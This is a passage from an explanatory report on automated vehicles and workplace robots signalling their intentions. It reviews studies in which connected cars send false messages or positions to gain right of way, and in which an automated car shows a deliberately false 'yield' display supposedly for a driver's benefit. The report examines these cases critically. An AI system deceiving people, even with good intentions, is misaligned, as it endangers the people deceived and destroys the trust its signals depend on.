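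### Connected cars that misreport

The clearest model of selfish deception on the road involves only automated cars. *Deception for Advantage in Connected and Automated Vehicle Decision-Making Games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) considers two cars that exchange radio messages as they approach a crossing without traffic lights. Each car decides once whether to keep its speed or yield. If both keep going, each incurs a penalty equivalent to 10,000 seconds of delay. If one yields, it loses only the time it spends waiting. With perfect information, the car ahead goes first and the other waits, which is also the best outcome for the two together.

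The car behind would prefer not to wait. It can send a false message that it has already decided to go, and the car ahead then does best to yield. In the simulations, the cars travel at 40 km/h and need 15 m to clear the crossing. With these figures, the model implies the following:

| Distance the deceiving car is behind | Time it saves | Time the other car loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.35 s | 1.35 s |
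| 5 m | 0.90 s | 1.80 s |
| 10 m | 0.45 s | 2.25 s |

When the two cars are level, the deception just moves the delay from one to the other. When the deceiving car is 10 m behind, the other car loses five times as much time as the deceiving car saves.

A car can also deceive more subtly by misreporting its position. The cars' sensors have a typical error of 10 cm, which a car can reduce to about 7 cm by averaging its own measurement with the other car's report. If the other car shifts its report by 20 cm, the average moves 10 cm in the deceiver's favour, and the false report is hard to distinguish from an ordinary measurement. In the simulations, this made the car ahead yield over a wider range of distances, but it also raised the risk of a collision when the cars were about 15 m apart, where both can only just go through safely. Li and colleagues conclude that deception can leave the two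 cars worse off overall than if they had no radio link.

They also argue that trust in the messages will fall to zero. Suppose the other car is ahead in half of all encounters and always sends "I am going first" when it is. If it also sends this message in 10% of the encounters in which it is behind, 91% of the messages are true. If it sends the message in every encounter, half of them are true, and the receiver would have assumed the same 50% chance without a message. The cheap talk has then become uninformative, and each car has to rely on its own sensors.

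Li and colleagues infer this collapse but do not simulate it; the car ahead in their simulations keeps using the false reports. Disbelief alone wouldn't protect that car, because with a crash penalty of 10,000 seconds, even a 1% chance that the other car is really going makes it sensible to yield. The messages stop affecting behaviour only when each car ignores them and expects the other to ignore them too.

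These findings about machines deceiving machines apply only partly to people. An automated car can check a reported position against its own measurements, and a company can tell its whole fleet to ignore a kind of message overnight. Li and colleagues recommend verification and control methods that tolerate false reports, and *Decision-Making under Deception at Intersections* (2026) reports simulations in which cars that allowed for the probability of deception suffered much less from it. Pedestrians have none of these tools, and the people who played against a deceptive robot arm mostly kept believing its movements for six rounds. An operator could therefore probably deceive people for longer than it could deceive other cars.

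### A false "yield" that might help the driver

Selfish deception can help other people by accident. In an earlier simulation by Morales Chavarro and colleagues, cars sent false information to a central controller to cross a junction first. This generally reduced the junction's capacity, but when some lanes were busier than others it occasionally improved the flow, because the cars queuing behind the deceiver also got through sooner.

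In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) describe that result and ask whether a car could deliberately deceive people for their benefit. They define benevolent deception as intentionally causing a false belief mainly to benefit the person deceived, or both parties. They study an unprotected left turn, in which a driver turns across the path of an oncoming car with no traffic signal to stop that car.

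Liu and colleagues used aerial video of a junction in Shanghai, filmed between 4:00 and 5:30 on a weekday afternoon, to extract 484 encounters between a left-turning car and one going straight on. They fitted a game to these encounters in which the car going straight acts first and the turning driver responds. Each side's payoff depends on its acceleration and on the acceleration it would need to avoid a collision. This version of the game predicted what the two cars did with 83.3% accuracy. The researchers then treated the car going straight as an automated one with an external display.

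In 47 encounters (9.7%), the cars were going to cross in an order that did not give the highest total payoff, and an honest display could have changed that order. With honest displays, the average total payoff in these encounters rose from 2.67 to 4.39, and most of the gain went to the turning driver.

False displays could widen the safety margin in 40 encounters (8.3%). In 28 of them, the automated car plans to go first but shows "yield". The turning driver is moving slowly and would rather wait even if the other car slows down. She believes the display and expects the automated car to reach the crossing point later than it will, so she brakes harder to pass behind it. The automated car never slows down, and the gap between them ends up wider than either would have left.

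Suppose the automated car will clear the crossing point in three seconds and the driver plans to arrive in five. If a "yield" display leads her to think the car will need four seconds, she slows down to arrive in six. The car still clears the point in three seconds, so the margin is three seconds instead of two.

In the other 12 encounters, the automated car plans to let the driver go first but signals that it will go first. She accelerates to get across ahead of it, and because the car then gives way, she clears the crossing point with more time to spare.

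Liu and colleagues expressed these margins as post-encroachment time (PET). These are the averages for the encounters they considered dangerous, in which it was under three seconds:

| | Encounters in which deception could work | PET without deception | PET with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car shows "yield" and goes first | 28 | 2.12 s | 2.23 s |
| Car shows "going first" and yields | 12 | 1.68 s | 1.98 s |

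The more common deception therefore adds only about a tenth of a second. Liu and colleagues calculated these figures from simple equations of motion and caution that the real paths may have differed.

They also simulated two typical encounters in more detail and found larger gains. PET rose from 2.7 to 3.4 seconds when the automated car went first and from 2.8 to 3.9 seconds when it yielded. However, the researchers chose the driver's response themselves. In the first encounter, they set her braking at 1.5 m/s² if undeceived and 2.5 m/s² if deceived. The simulation shows how much room harder braking would create, but an experiment is needed to test whether a false sign makes people brake harder.

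### Twenty-four drivers in a simulator

Liu and colleagues tested 24 licensed drivers aged 21 to 27 in a virtual-reality simulator. Each driver turned left while an automated car came the other way. A red arrow on the car signalled that it would go first, and a green arrow signalled that it would yield. Every driver drove with no display, with a truthful display, and with a display that followed the game and could therefore be false. The researchers warned half of the drivers beforehand that the display might be false and told the other half nothing.

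| | No display | Truthful display | Display that could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, uninformed drivers | 2.80 s | 3.27 s | 3.40 s |
| Trust from 0 to 10, uninformed drivers | – | 8.25 | 8.08 |
| Trust from 0 to 10, warned drivers | – | 5.17 | 4.58 |

(The paper gives the two increases in PET as 18.5% and 23.3%. Measured from 2.80 seconds they are 16.8% and 21.4%, so the researchers may have used a slightly lower baseline.)

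Most of the improvement came from having a display at all. The truthful display added 0.47 seconds to the margin, and allowing it to be false added another 0.13 seconds.

Liu and colleagues put more weight on a subgroup. Six of the 12 uninformed drivers had a larger PET with the display that could be false than with the truthful one, and their average rose by 22.9%, from 2.92 to 3.59 seconds. But this subgroup includes only the drivers who improved. The whole group's average rose from 3.27 to 3.40 seconds, so the other six drivers' average must have fallen by 11%, from about 3.62 seconds to about 3.21. Even if the two drives had differed only by chance, roughly half the drivers would have improved, and averaging only their results would have shown a large gain.

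A rough calculation from the same numbers, assuming the drivers' changes follow a bell curve, suggests that a difference of at least 0.13 seconds in either direction would turn up about half the time even if false displays had no effect. A study would need about 210 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.13 seconds.

Practice could also explain a small gain. Liu and colleagues list the drives in the order no display, truthful display, possibly false display, and do not report varying that order. If all participants followed it, they had the most practice by the time they drove with the possibly false display.

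They also don't report how often the display was false. When they simulated a wide range of starting speeds and accelerations, deception could succeed in 14% of cases. If the display was false that often in the experiment, raising the average margin by 0.13 seconds would have required each false arrow to add about 0.9 seconds, three times the larger of the two gains calculated from the dangerous Shanghai encounters.

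The warned drivers trusted the display much less, and the two cars together took longer to get past the crossing point than they did with unwarned drivers or with no display. The warned drivers' safety margin, measured by PET, was similar to that of the unwarned drivers when the display could be false, and significantly larger when it was truthful. This surprised the researchers, who had designed their method for drivers who trust the display. Suspicious drivers probably hang back, which takes longer but keeps them further from the other car.

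An average margin also doesn't show the worst outcome, in which the driver accepts a false "yield" and turns in front of a car that isn't slowing. The deception depends on predicting that she will decline the offer. The game was wrong about one encounter in six even without a display, and a false green arrow gives her a new reason to go. The car might brake if it notices her starting to turn, but the arrows in the experiment stayed on for at least two seconds, and at 40 km/h a car travels 22 m in that time.

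Suppose that a successful deception reduces the chance of a crash from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, but a driver who accepts the false offer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing. Deception then prevents more crashes than it causes only if fewer than about 1 in 200 drivers accept. This threshold is so low because crashes were already unlikely in the encounters where deception might help.

The opposite deception is much safer. If a car shows "going first" and then yields, a driver who believes the sign and stops loses a few seconds while both cars wait. Liu and colleagues introduce benevolent deception with this example, but it accounts for only 12 of the 40 encounters they found.

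The paper describes its study of selfish and benevolent deception as a theoretical exploration that is not meant to advocate either. It concludes that a car should disclose its intention early and truthfully.

### The argument for allowing it

Somebody who thinks Liu and colleagues are too cautious could argue that a false display is permissible if four things are true:

1. It benefits the person deceived.
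2. It works reliably enough to do more good than harm.
3. No honest signal or manoeuvre would do as well.
4. It doesn't erode the trust that makes displays useful.

Some people would reject the argument for false displays whatever the facts. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018) notes that Kant considered lying fundamentally wrong, and asks whether people have a right not to be deceived by robots. It also gives the consequentialist reply that a rescue robot might save a panicking person's life by calming her with a falsehood. The argument for false displays is also consequentialist, so its strength depends on the facts.

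The driver doesn't obviously benefit. In the 28 encounters with a false "yield", she brakes harder and waits while the operator's car goes through without slowing. From outside, this looks like selfish deception. The car in Liu and colleagues' model chooses the order that maximises the sum of the two sides' payoffs, which can rise even when hers falls. Of the 47 encounters that an honest display could improve, she ended up worse off in 22. The rule could instead permit a false display only when the driver herself gains. That would be an improvement, but the operator would estimate her gain with its own formula and would have a reason to overestimate it.

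The evidence that the deception works is a gain of 0.13 seconds, which could easily be due to chance. The simulator also can't show how often drivers on a real road would accept a false "yield". Because each success gains so little, whether the policy saves lives or leads to more deaths depends on that rate.

A car has several honest ways to create the same margin. If it is going first at 40 km/h, with 40 m to go, it can arrive 0.13 seconds sooner by averaging 41.5 km/h. If the speed limit rules that out, it can slow down and let the driver turn first, or show "going first" earlier so that she has longer to adjust. The warned drivers who saw truthful arrows kept a larger margin than uninformed drivers who saw the same arrows, so a reminder to be careful may provide some of the extra margin that the false arrow was meant to create.

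Defenders can answer that all of these take time, and that in an emergency there may be none to spare. The truth might make things worse in the case of the rescue robot, but it is harder to think of such a case on the road. People in a traffic emergency most need to know where the car is about to go, and a false display of intent misleads them about that.

Repeated use creates the most serious problem. If an operator used a false "yield" at all 28 opportunities that Liu and colleagues found in 484 encounters, the false sign would appear in at least 5.8% of the encounters in which the car went first. In the crossing example, a pedestrian should act on the sign only if that figure is below 3.8%, and even this threshold assumes an unrealistically low harm from a collision. A pedestrian who knew about the policy should stop relying on "yield" altogether, while one who didn't might step out in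 response to a false sign meant for a driver across the junction. The model has only two parties, so it doesn't account for this risk to a pedestrian nearby.

The operator could ration its deceptions. For a serious injury, the limit was about one false display in 2,600 encounters with cars that do not yield. To stay below it, the operator would have to pass up at least 149 of every 150 opportunities to deceive, even if its displays never failed for any other reason. It is hard to see why a company would accept the legal and ethical trouble for so little benefit.

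The policy can't rely on secrecy to preserve trust, so it would have to work on people who know about it. A fleet shows its signs to millions of people, some of whom film the cars, and regulators and courts can demand the logs. A law that allowed the practice would also have to be public. People may still miss a deception when it happens. The uninformed drivers seem to have noticed little, since they rated the two displays almost equally. *Deception detection in educational AI*, a small study of Japanese middle-school pupils, found that most of them thought a robot was telling the truth when it was deceiving them.

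This makes consent difficult as well. Adults sometimes agree to be deceived, as when they watch a magician, and a city's residents might well agree to occasional false signs for the sake of safety. But by asking them, the city tells them that the signs can be false, which puts them in roughly the position of the warned drivers. Those drivers' encounters were slower with the display than without it, so the city would have done better to leave it off.

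The warning in the experiment may have been harsher than necessary. The researchers told drivers that the display might be false, but not that it would be false only to protect them. People who heard the full reason, and had years to get used to the idea, might keep more of their trust, but a single session with 12 drivers can't show whether they would. Even so, a pedestrian who trusts a company's motives still can't tell whether a particular "yield" is false.

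### Which deceptions people accept

Surveys suggest that people do not condemn every deception by a robot. Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested Danaher's three categories on 498 people, each of whom read one short story. In the story about external state deception, a robot caring for a woman with Alzheimer's disease tells her that her late husband will soon be home. In the story about hidden state deception, a robot housekeeper secretly films a guest in a rented home. In the story about superficial state deception, a shop robot complains of pain while helping to move something heavy.

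| | Approval (−100 to +100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Readers who named someone else as deceptive too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | +22.7 | 62.4 | about 1 in 5 |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | about 4 in 5 |
| Complaint of pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | about 1 in 4 |

Readers considered the lie about the husband and the complaint of pain similarly deceptive, but on average approved only of the first. Of those who read about the husband, 58% gave a common reason, such as preventing harm or sparing the woman's feelings, when asked how they would justify what the robot did. Ten people said the lie couldn't be justified, compared with 58 who said this of the secret filming.

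Readers disagreed more than these averages suggest. Approval of the lie about the husband had a standard deviation of 59 points, so many readers must have disapproved of it. Each category also had only one story. Guests in a rented home may object to the filming because it invades their privacy, whatever they think about deception. Finally, the readers were judging a lie told to somebody else, and nobody asked for that person's view.

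People who do care work may be stricter about well-meant deception. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, a qualitative study of technology for elder care, professional caregivers disliked the suggestion that a robot called Pepper could speak in the voice of a user's loved one. They called it fake and deceptive, even though the aim there is also to comfort somebody.

None of these studies covered cars. The approval for a lie that prevents harm suggests that people might accept a false "yield" signal if they believed it prevented crashes. Danaher also cites research by Malle and colleagues, who found that people expect robots to weigh consequences more than they expect humans to. That research used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, which resemble traffic more than friendship. But a driver would be judging a company that had deceived her and whose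 car had gone through the junction first.

She would probably hold the company responsible. Of the 161 people who read about the secret filming, 111 said that the property's owner or manager was also being deceptive, and 16 said the same of the robot's programmer or creator. Rosero and colleagues suggest that in such cases people see the robot as a tool for somebody else's deception. If drivers saw a false "yield" the same way, a company that deceived them with good intentions could lose their trust in everything else its cars display.

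## Robots and workers in shared workplaces

In many warehouses and factories, mobile robots carry goods through the aisles and robot arms work next to people. Like pedestrians, the workers often have to guess what a machine will do next. But workers meet the same machines every day, can be trained, and work for the company that chose the machines. Each of these differences affects how useful a signal is.

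### Daily meetings, training and one employer

Repetition helps workers learn how reliable a signal is. Suppose a robot's "yielding" light has to be right more than 9,999 times in 10,000 before a worker should step in front of the robot, as in the crossing example with a serious injury. By Laplace's rule, she needs to see about 10,000 correct lights in a row to be that confident. A pedestrian who sees ten a day would need almost three years. A picker (a worker who collects goods from shelves) who sees 60 a shift would need 167 shifts, and a crew of 50 who pool their experience would need fewer than four. Workers would have to start again after a software update. Pooling also works only if somebody records the failures.

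Most workers will feel sure much sooner than that. By the end of her first shift, the picker has seen more than three times as many correct lights as the pedestrians in the Leeds simulator saw before the first false one.

Workers can learn what arbitrary signals mean through training. A pedestrian may never find out what a pulsing strip of light means, but an employer can explain the signal and its limits on a worker's first day. Agency staff, visitors and lorry drivers may miss the briefing, so a signal that needs explaining can still confuse some people on the floor.

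The employer also has less reason to bluff than a robotaxi operator, because it pays for the worker's time as well as the robot's. If the worker's time costs $24 an hour and the robot's costs $6, a four-second wait costs the employer 2.7 cents when the worker waits and 0.7 cents when the robot does, so the employer wants the robot to give way. If a late robot would hold up a whole production line, the employer can order workers to let robots go first instead of bluffing. It may still want workers to think the robots are safer than they are, so that the workers keep up their pace.

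### A blind corner in a warehouse

Suppose a robot and a worker each move at 1.5 m/s along the middle of aisles 2.4 m wide, and will reach the same junction at the same moment. Tall racks block their view of each other until both are 2.4 m from the point where their paths cross, 1.6 seconds before they would meet. If the robot detects her at once, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², it stops in about 1.6 m. With an unstable load it may be able to brake at only 0.5 m/s², and would then need 2.7 m to stop, more than the 2.4 m available.

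A pedestrian can usually see the car whose intent she is trying to guess, but a worker who can't yet see a robot doesn't know that it is there or whether it will turn into her aisle. The robot's controller hasn't detected her either, so it can't have planned to yield to her. At this point, an honest signal can show her where the robot is going, but not that it will stop for her.

| Signal | What she learns before she can see the robot | How it can fail |
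|---|---|---|
| Path projected onto the floor | A robot is coming, and which way it will turn | Sunlight washes it out, or she is looking at her handheld scanner |
| Beeping | A robot is nearby | Echoes obscure the direction, and other robots beep too |
| Lights on the robot's body | Little, apart from a glow on the racks | The racks block them |
| A head that turns towards the route | Nothing | The racks block it |
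| Augmented-reality glasses | Where the robot is and where it is going | Some vehicles don't appear in them |

If the robot projects its path 3 m ahead, the line enters the junction before the robot does. She can see the end of the line when the robot is still about 4.6 m from the crossing point, 3.1 seconds before they would meet. The projection gives her about 1.5 seconds more warning than seeing the robot itself would.

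Projecting a robot's planned path onto the floor helps workers only if the robot follows the line. If the controller changes the route to avoid a pallet, the old line may show a path the robot will no longer take. A stricter rule would let the robot drive only over floor that it has lit for at least two seconds. The robot would then have to pause for two seconds before taking a new route, and it would stop if its projector broke.

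Glasses that draw images over the wearer's view don't need a line of sight to the robot. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) describes a system that shows mobile robots through walls, and *ARROCH* (2021) points out that projections, unlike overlays in glasses, require the person to be close to the robot. But a worker who has learned to rely on the glasses may assume a corner is clear when they show nothing there. A contractor's forklift that isn't connected to the system would then be more dangerous to her than if she had no glasses.

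The robot could also slow down. At 0.75 m/s it would come into view 1.8 m from the crossing point and could stop in 0.8 m, even with the unstable load. Covering the last 3 m at half speed adds two seconds per corner. An employer that installs projectors so that robots can keep up their speed saves those two seconds but makes the worker's safety depend partly on whether she looks at the floor.

### Experiments with mobile robots

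In *Bi-directional navigation intent communication using spatial augmented reality and eye-tracking glasses* (Chadalavada, Andreasson and colleagues, 2020), a robotic forklift projected its direction and path onto the floor. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, reports that the projection helped people feel safe and let them choose safer walking paths and get closer to the robot without triggering a safety shutdown.

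A projection can be simple. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) describes a 2015 design that showed the planned path as a green line, with a white line on each side to mark the range in which the robot would avoid collisions. In a thesis on the same approach, Chadalavada (2016) had people rate the robot and compared the results with how humans signal their intentions to each other. Showing the robot's path and the space it would soon occupy was enough to improve people's response. Such ratings are better evidence that people like a projection than that it prevents collisions.

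*Seeing Thru Walls* summarises two studies in which projection did better than other signals. Projected paths worked better than flashing lights in Hetherington's study, and people in Andersen's study made fewer errors with a projector than with text or a monitor.

Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, compared lights with a talking, gesturing figure. They mounted NAO, a small humanoid robot, on a wheeled base with a strip of LEDs. In one condition only the LEDs signalled. In the other, NAO turned its head, gestured and spoke, for example pointing left and announcing "Turning left." The researchers showed videos to 97 people online and demonstrated the robot to 139 visitors at the Deutsches Museum in Munich, where an experimenter controlled it by hand. These are the shares of people who chose the right meaning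 from a list, with both groups combined:

| Message | Head, gestures and voice | Lights only |
|---|---|---|
| The robot wants attention | 85% | 39% |
| It is about to turn | 77% | 33% |
| It has an error | 91% | 77% |

People did much better on screen than in person. They averaged 65% correct answers online and 35% in the museum, and the lights had the largest drop. The researchers suggest noise, distraction and viewing angle as likely reasons. The museum visitors had nothing to do except watch the robot, so a worker pushing a trolley might well do worse.

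The result for turning may also overstate how well both signals worked, because the list offered only "announced to turn", without a direction. At a junction, a worker needs to know which way the robot will turn. The light swept from left to right while the robot announced a left turn, which makes sense only to someone facing the robot, whose right is the robot's left. To someone walking behind it, a sweep to the right would suggest a right turn.

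However, nobody had taught these people what the lights meant. A trained workforce could learn the turn signal in a minute, so the 33% is a better guide to how visitors and new staff would cope than experienced workers. Training would not remove the museum's noise or awkward angles, though.

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, tested a wider range of signals on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. 210 people each watched ten clips online and predicted the robot's next move. When the robot gave no signal, they were right about 14% of the time, no better than guessing among the six possible answers. Leaning, crouching and limb movements raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. The text and speech usually named the next move, so those participants mostly didn't have to infer it.

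People's confidence did not match their accuracy. Those who saw no signal were guessing, yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. Those who saw body movements were right three times as often but rated their confidence at about 4.2. In some clips the signals contradicted each other, for instance when the robot leaned left under the text "turning right", and people were still about as confident as with no signal. This is worrying, even though they were watching videos in safety, because people in a warehouse ought to stop when a robot's signals conflict.

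Few studies in the wider literature cover people who are busy with something else. Pascher and colleagues found 77 papers describing 172 separate signals of what a robot intended or needed. Of those papers, 42 were set in workplaces, five in homes and two outdoors, and 28 didn't specify a place. The workplaces include offices and generic work rooms, so the 42 papers were not necessarily trials with workers on shift. In 47 papers the person was an observer whose main job was to supervise the robot. Only six included a coworker, meaning someone doing their own task in the same space, like the picker at the corner.

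### A robot arm at a shared bench

A worker and a robot arm take parts from the same row of bins. She doesn't know which bin the arm will go to next or when it will start. When it isn't moving, she doesn't know whether it has finished or only paused.

Suppose the arm's gripper is 60 cm from the next bin and moves at 0.5 m/s, so it takes 1.2 seconds to get there. In the earlier bottle example, the observer was only about two-thirds sure of the target halfway through the straight reach. If the same is true here, the worker still isn't certain that she needs to pull her hand back when she has about 0.6 seconds left to do it. With legible motion, she would know sooner. A screen that shows the bin number one second before the arm starts would give her 2.2 seconds, enough to choose another part before the arm arrives.

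Aubert and colleagues, whose study Pascher and colleagues summarise, tested this situation with a humanoid robot whose display showed the number of the next bin. The display and the robot's motion worked better together than either did alone. A worker who is looking at her own parts may miss the number and notice the arm, or the other way round. Extra signals brought no such gain in accuracy for Spot, but text alone already gave 88% correct answers.

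A projector can display a robot's message on the workpiece itself. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* describes a 2016 manufacturing system that found the edges of a car door and projected onto it the parts the robot had identified and the actions it intended to take. If the projected outline is 5 cm away from the real edge, the worker can see before the arm moves that the robot has located the door incorrectly. The display fails when the worker's arms cast shadows on the door, which is most likely where she is working.

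A robot head that looks at the next bin is easy to understand. Pascher and colleagues cite a study in which people understood a robot well when it looked at an object while a voice described it. But many robot arms have no head, and when one does, a glance at a bin could mean that the robot is inspecting it or about to reach in. A spoken bin number would avoid the ambiguity if the worker can hear it through ear protection and understands the language.

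Augmented reality can show too much. In a system by Tsamis and colleagues, a headset shows the wearer a semi-transparent red sphere around the robot arm, marking the space in which the arm is meant to move. If the sphere covers the whole bench for the whole shift, the wearer can see where the arm could go but not where it is going next.

In Schreiter and colleagues' experiment, the idle robot pulsed green, a common industrial sign for "normal operation" or "ready". Suppose a robot arm has stopped because a worker leaned in to free a jammed part, and will restart when she leans back. A green light would be accurate, but because green means "go" on the road, she might think it is safe to put her hand in again. She needs a separate signal that means "paused, will restart when you move away".

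### Constant warnings and closer workers

Workers stop reacting to a signal that seldom matters, an effect psychologists call habituation. Suppose robots pass a picker 300 times a shift, beeping each time, but she needs to get out of the way only three times, so 99% of the beeps are irrelevant to her. Looking up for one second at each beep would take five minutes a shift, and she would probably stop within days.

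A robot could beep only when its controller predicts that its path will cross a worker's. If it beeps 12 times a shift and catches two of the three real conflicts, one beep in six warns of a real conflict, so the worker has a better reason to look up when she hears one. But she may also come to assume that silence means safety, and the conflict that the controller misses is likely to be at a blind corner, where it can't detect her.

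Pascher and colleagues describe a robot by Bolano and colleagues that sounds an alert only when it detects a possible collision. A selective alert like this is still the better choice if the robot slows down at blind corners whether or not it has detected anyone. Pascher and colleagues also note that coworkers and bystanders often need something to draw their attention before they can take in a message about the robot's movement, yet only 13 of the 172 signals in their review were meant to get attention.

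Short experiments can't measure habituation. Sessions at the museum lasted about 30 minutes, and participants in Cohen and colleagues' study watched ten clips. A warehouse could test for it by changing the warning in half its aisles and comparing how often people looked up in the first week and in the sixth month.

Visual signals compete for attention too. When four robots meet at a junction, each projecting its path, a worker trying to work out which line belongs to which robot may not notice a human-driven forklift behind her. In the virtual street experiment, people waited longer when there were displays on both lanes, which suggests that this could happen, though those pedestrians had no other task.

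Showing the path may also lead people to stand closer to it. That was part of the benefit in Chadalavada and colleagues' experiment, because unnecessary shutdowns waste time. A robot that stops needlessly 40 times a day, for ten seconds each time, loses nearly seven minutes. But distance protects people from unforeseen errors. Suppose a worker keeps 2 m from a robot whose route she doesn't know and 0.6 m from one that projects its route. If the robot drifts sideways towards her at 0.5 m/s, she has four seconds to react at 2 m and 1.2 seconds at 0.6 m.

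Seeing a robot's projected route lets a worker stand closer to it, but whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens when the projection is wrong. She loses little if the robot stops for anyone near its actual path, whatever it projects. But if the employer has reduced the robot's safety distance because workers can now see its route, the robot could injure somebody when the projection is wrong.

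### What the employer can record about workers

Robots also need information about workers, and an employer can keep it. A radio tag on the picker's jacket could alert the robot to her long before its own sensors detect her. The robot could then slow down without her having to notice anything, so the tag may well be a better solution to the blind corner than any display. But the employer could also use the tag to record how long she spends in the toilet.

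Chadalavada and colleagues also studied communication from people to robots, using eye-tracking glasses. Where a worker looks could help a robot predict where she means to walk. A stored record of her gaze would also show whether she had been reading labels or watching a colleague, and she might not know that her employer could look it up.

In both examples, the robot needs the information for only a few seconds and doesn't need her identity. A tag that broadcasts "person here", with no name or stored history, would prevent the collision just as well. An employer who says that safety requires keeping a named record for months should have to explain which accident the name would prevent.

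Recording can also change how workers use the robots. People in laboratory games took advantage of machines, and a worker who knows that robots always stop could keep stepping in front of them. A log of who caused each stop would discourage that. But if stops count against her, she may squeeze past a robot when she should let it stop. She also may not report a robot that showed a "yielding" light without yielding, if the report would draw attention to where she was standing.

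The employer also has the pooled record of how often the signals fail. It may know that the "yielding" light was wrong 12 times last year, while each worker saw at most one of those failures and put it down to chance. If the employer published the number of failures and encounters every month, workers would have better evidence than its assurance that the robots always stop.

### What European law requires

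The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers industrial robots but not ordinary motor vehicles. It will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Annex III lists the health and safety requirements, and gives different people different information:

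| Who | What the machine has to provide |
|---|---|
| Operator | Its planned actions, in a comprehensible form |
| Person in a danger zone | A warning before the machine starts, with time to leave, if nobody at the controls can check the zone and the machine can still start with someone in it |
| Remote supervisor | A complete and accurate view of an autonomous mobile machine's operation and movement, with alerts about danger |
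| National authority, on reasoned request | Data on the safety decisions of software-based systems, kept for one year |

The duty to communicate planned actions applies "where relevant" to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine has to communicate, for example, "what it is going to do and why". The clause doesn't require the stated reason to be the real cause of the action, and the tests of driving models showed that the two can differ.

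The duty is also owed only to operators, whom the regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. That includes a worker who starts and adjusts the arm at her bench, but probably not the picker at the blind corner, who may be the one the robot hits. The warning before starting doesn't help the picker much either, because for mobile machines it applies only to reversing.

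Other requirements protect her less directly. An autonomous mobile machine has to work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles near it, or do both. Manufacturers also have to adapt their measures against contact and psychological stress to spaces that people and machines share without working together. If risks remain, the machine has to carry the necessary warnings. The European Union regulation requires manufacturers to remove hazards first, then add protection, and only then inform people about the remaining risk, so they can't use a projected line as a substitute for making the robot able to stop in time.

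The regulation also requires that the information needed to control a machine not overload the operator, and that warning devices be unambiguous and easy to perceive. Constant beeping from 20 robots would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

The data on safety decisions exist only to show authorities that the machine complies, so these provisions do not give an injured worker access to them. The provisions also do not limit what else an employer may record about her, which is mainly a matter for data protection law.

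An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the part on machinery. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment doesn't rewrite the duty to communicate planned actions.

Manufacturers still have to decide what makes a signal comprehensible. Schreiter and colleagues write that current industrial standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and the American standard B56.5, offer little guidance on this. They don't say whether they mean the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, and they don't discuss ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks. According to EUROGIP, there are not yet any harmonised AI standards that manufacturers could follow to show that they comply with the Machinery Regulation.

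For now, a flashing yellow light could mean a turn on one robot and a fault on another in a plant that buys from two makers. An employer can write one set of signals into its purchase contracts and refuse robots that don't use it, while a city would struggle to make competing robotaxi companies agree on a signal.
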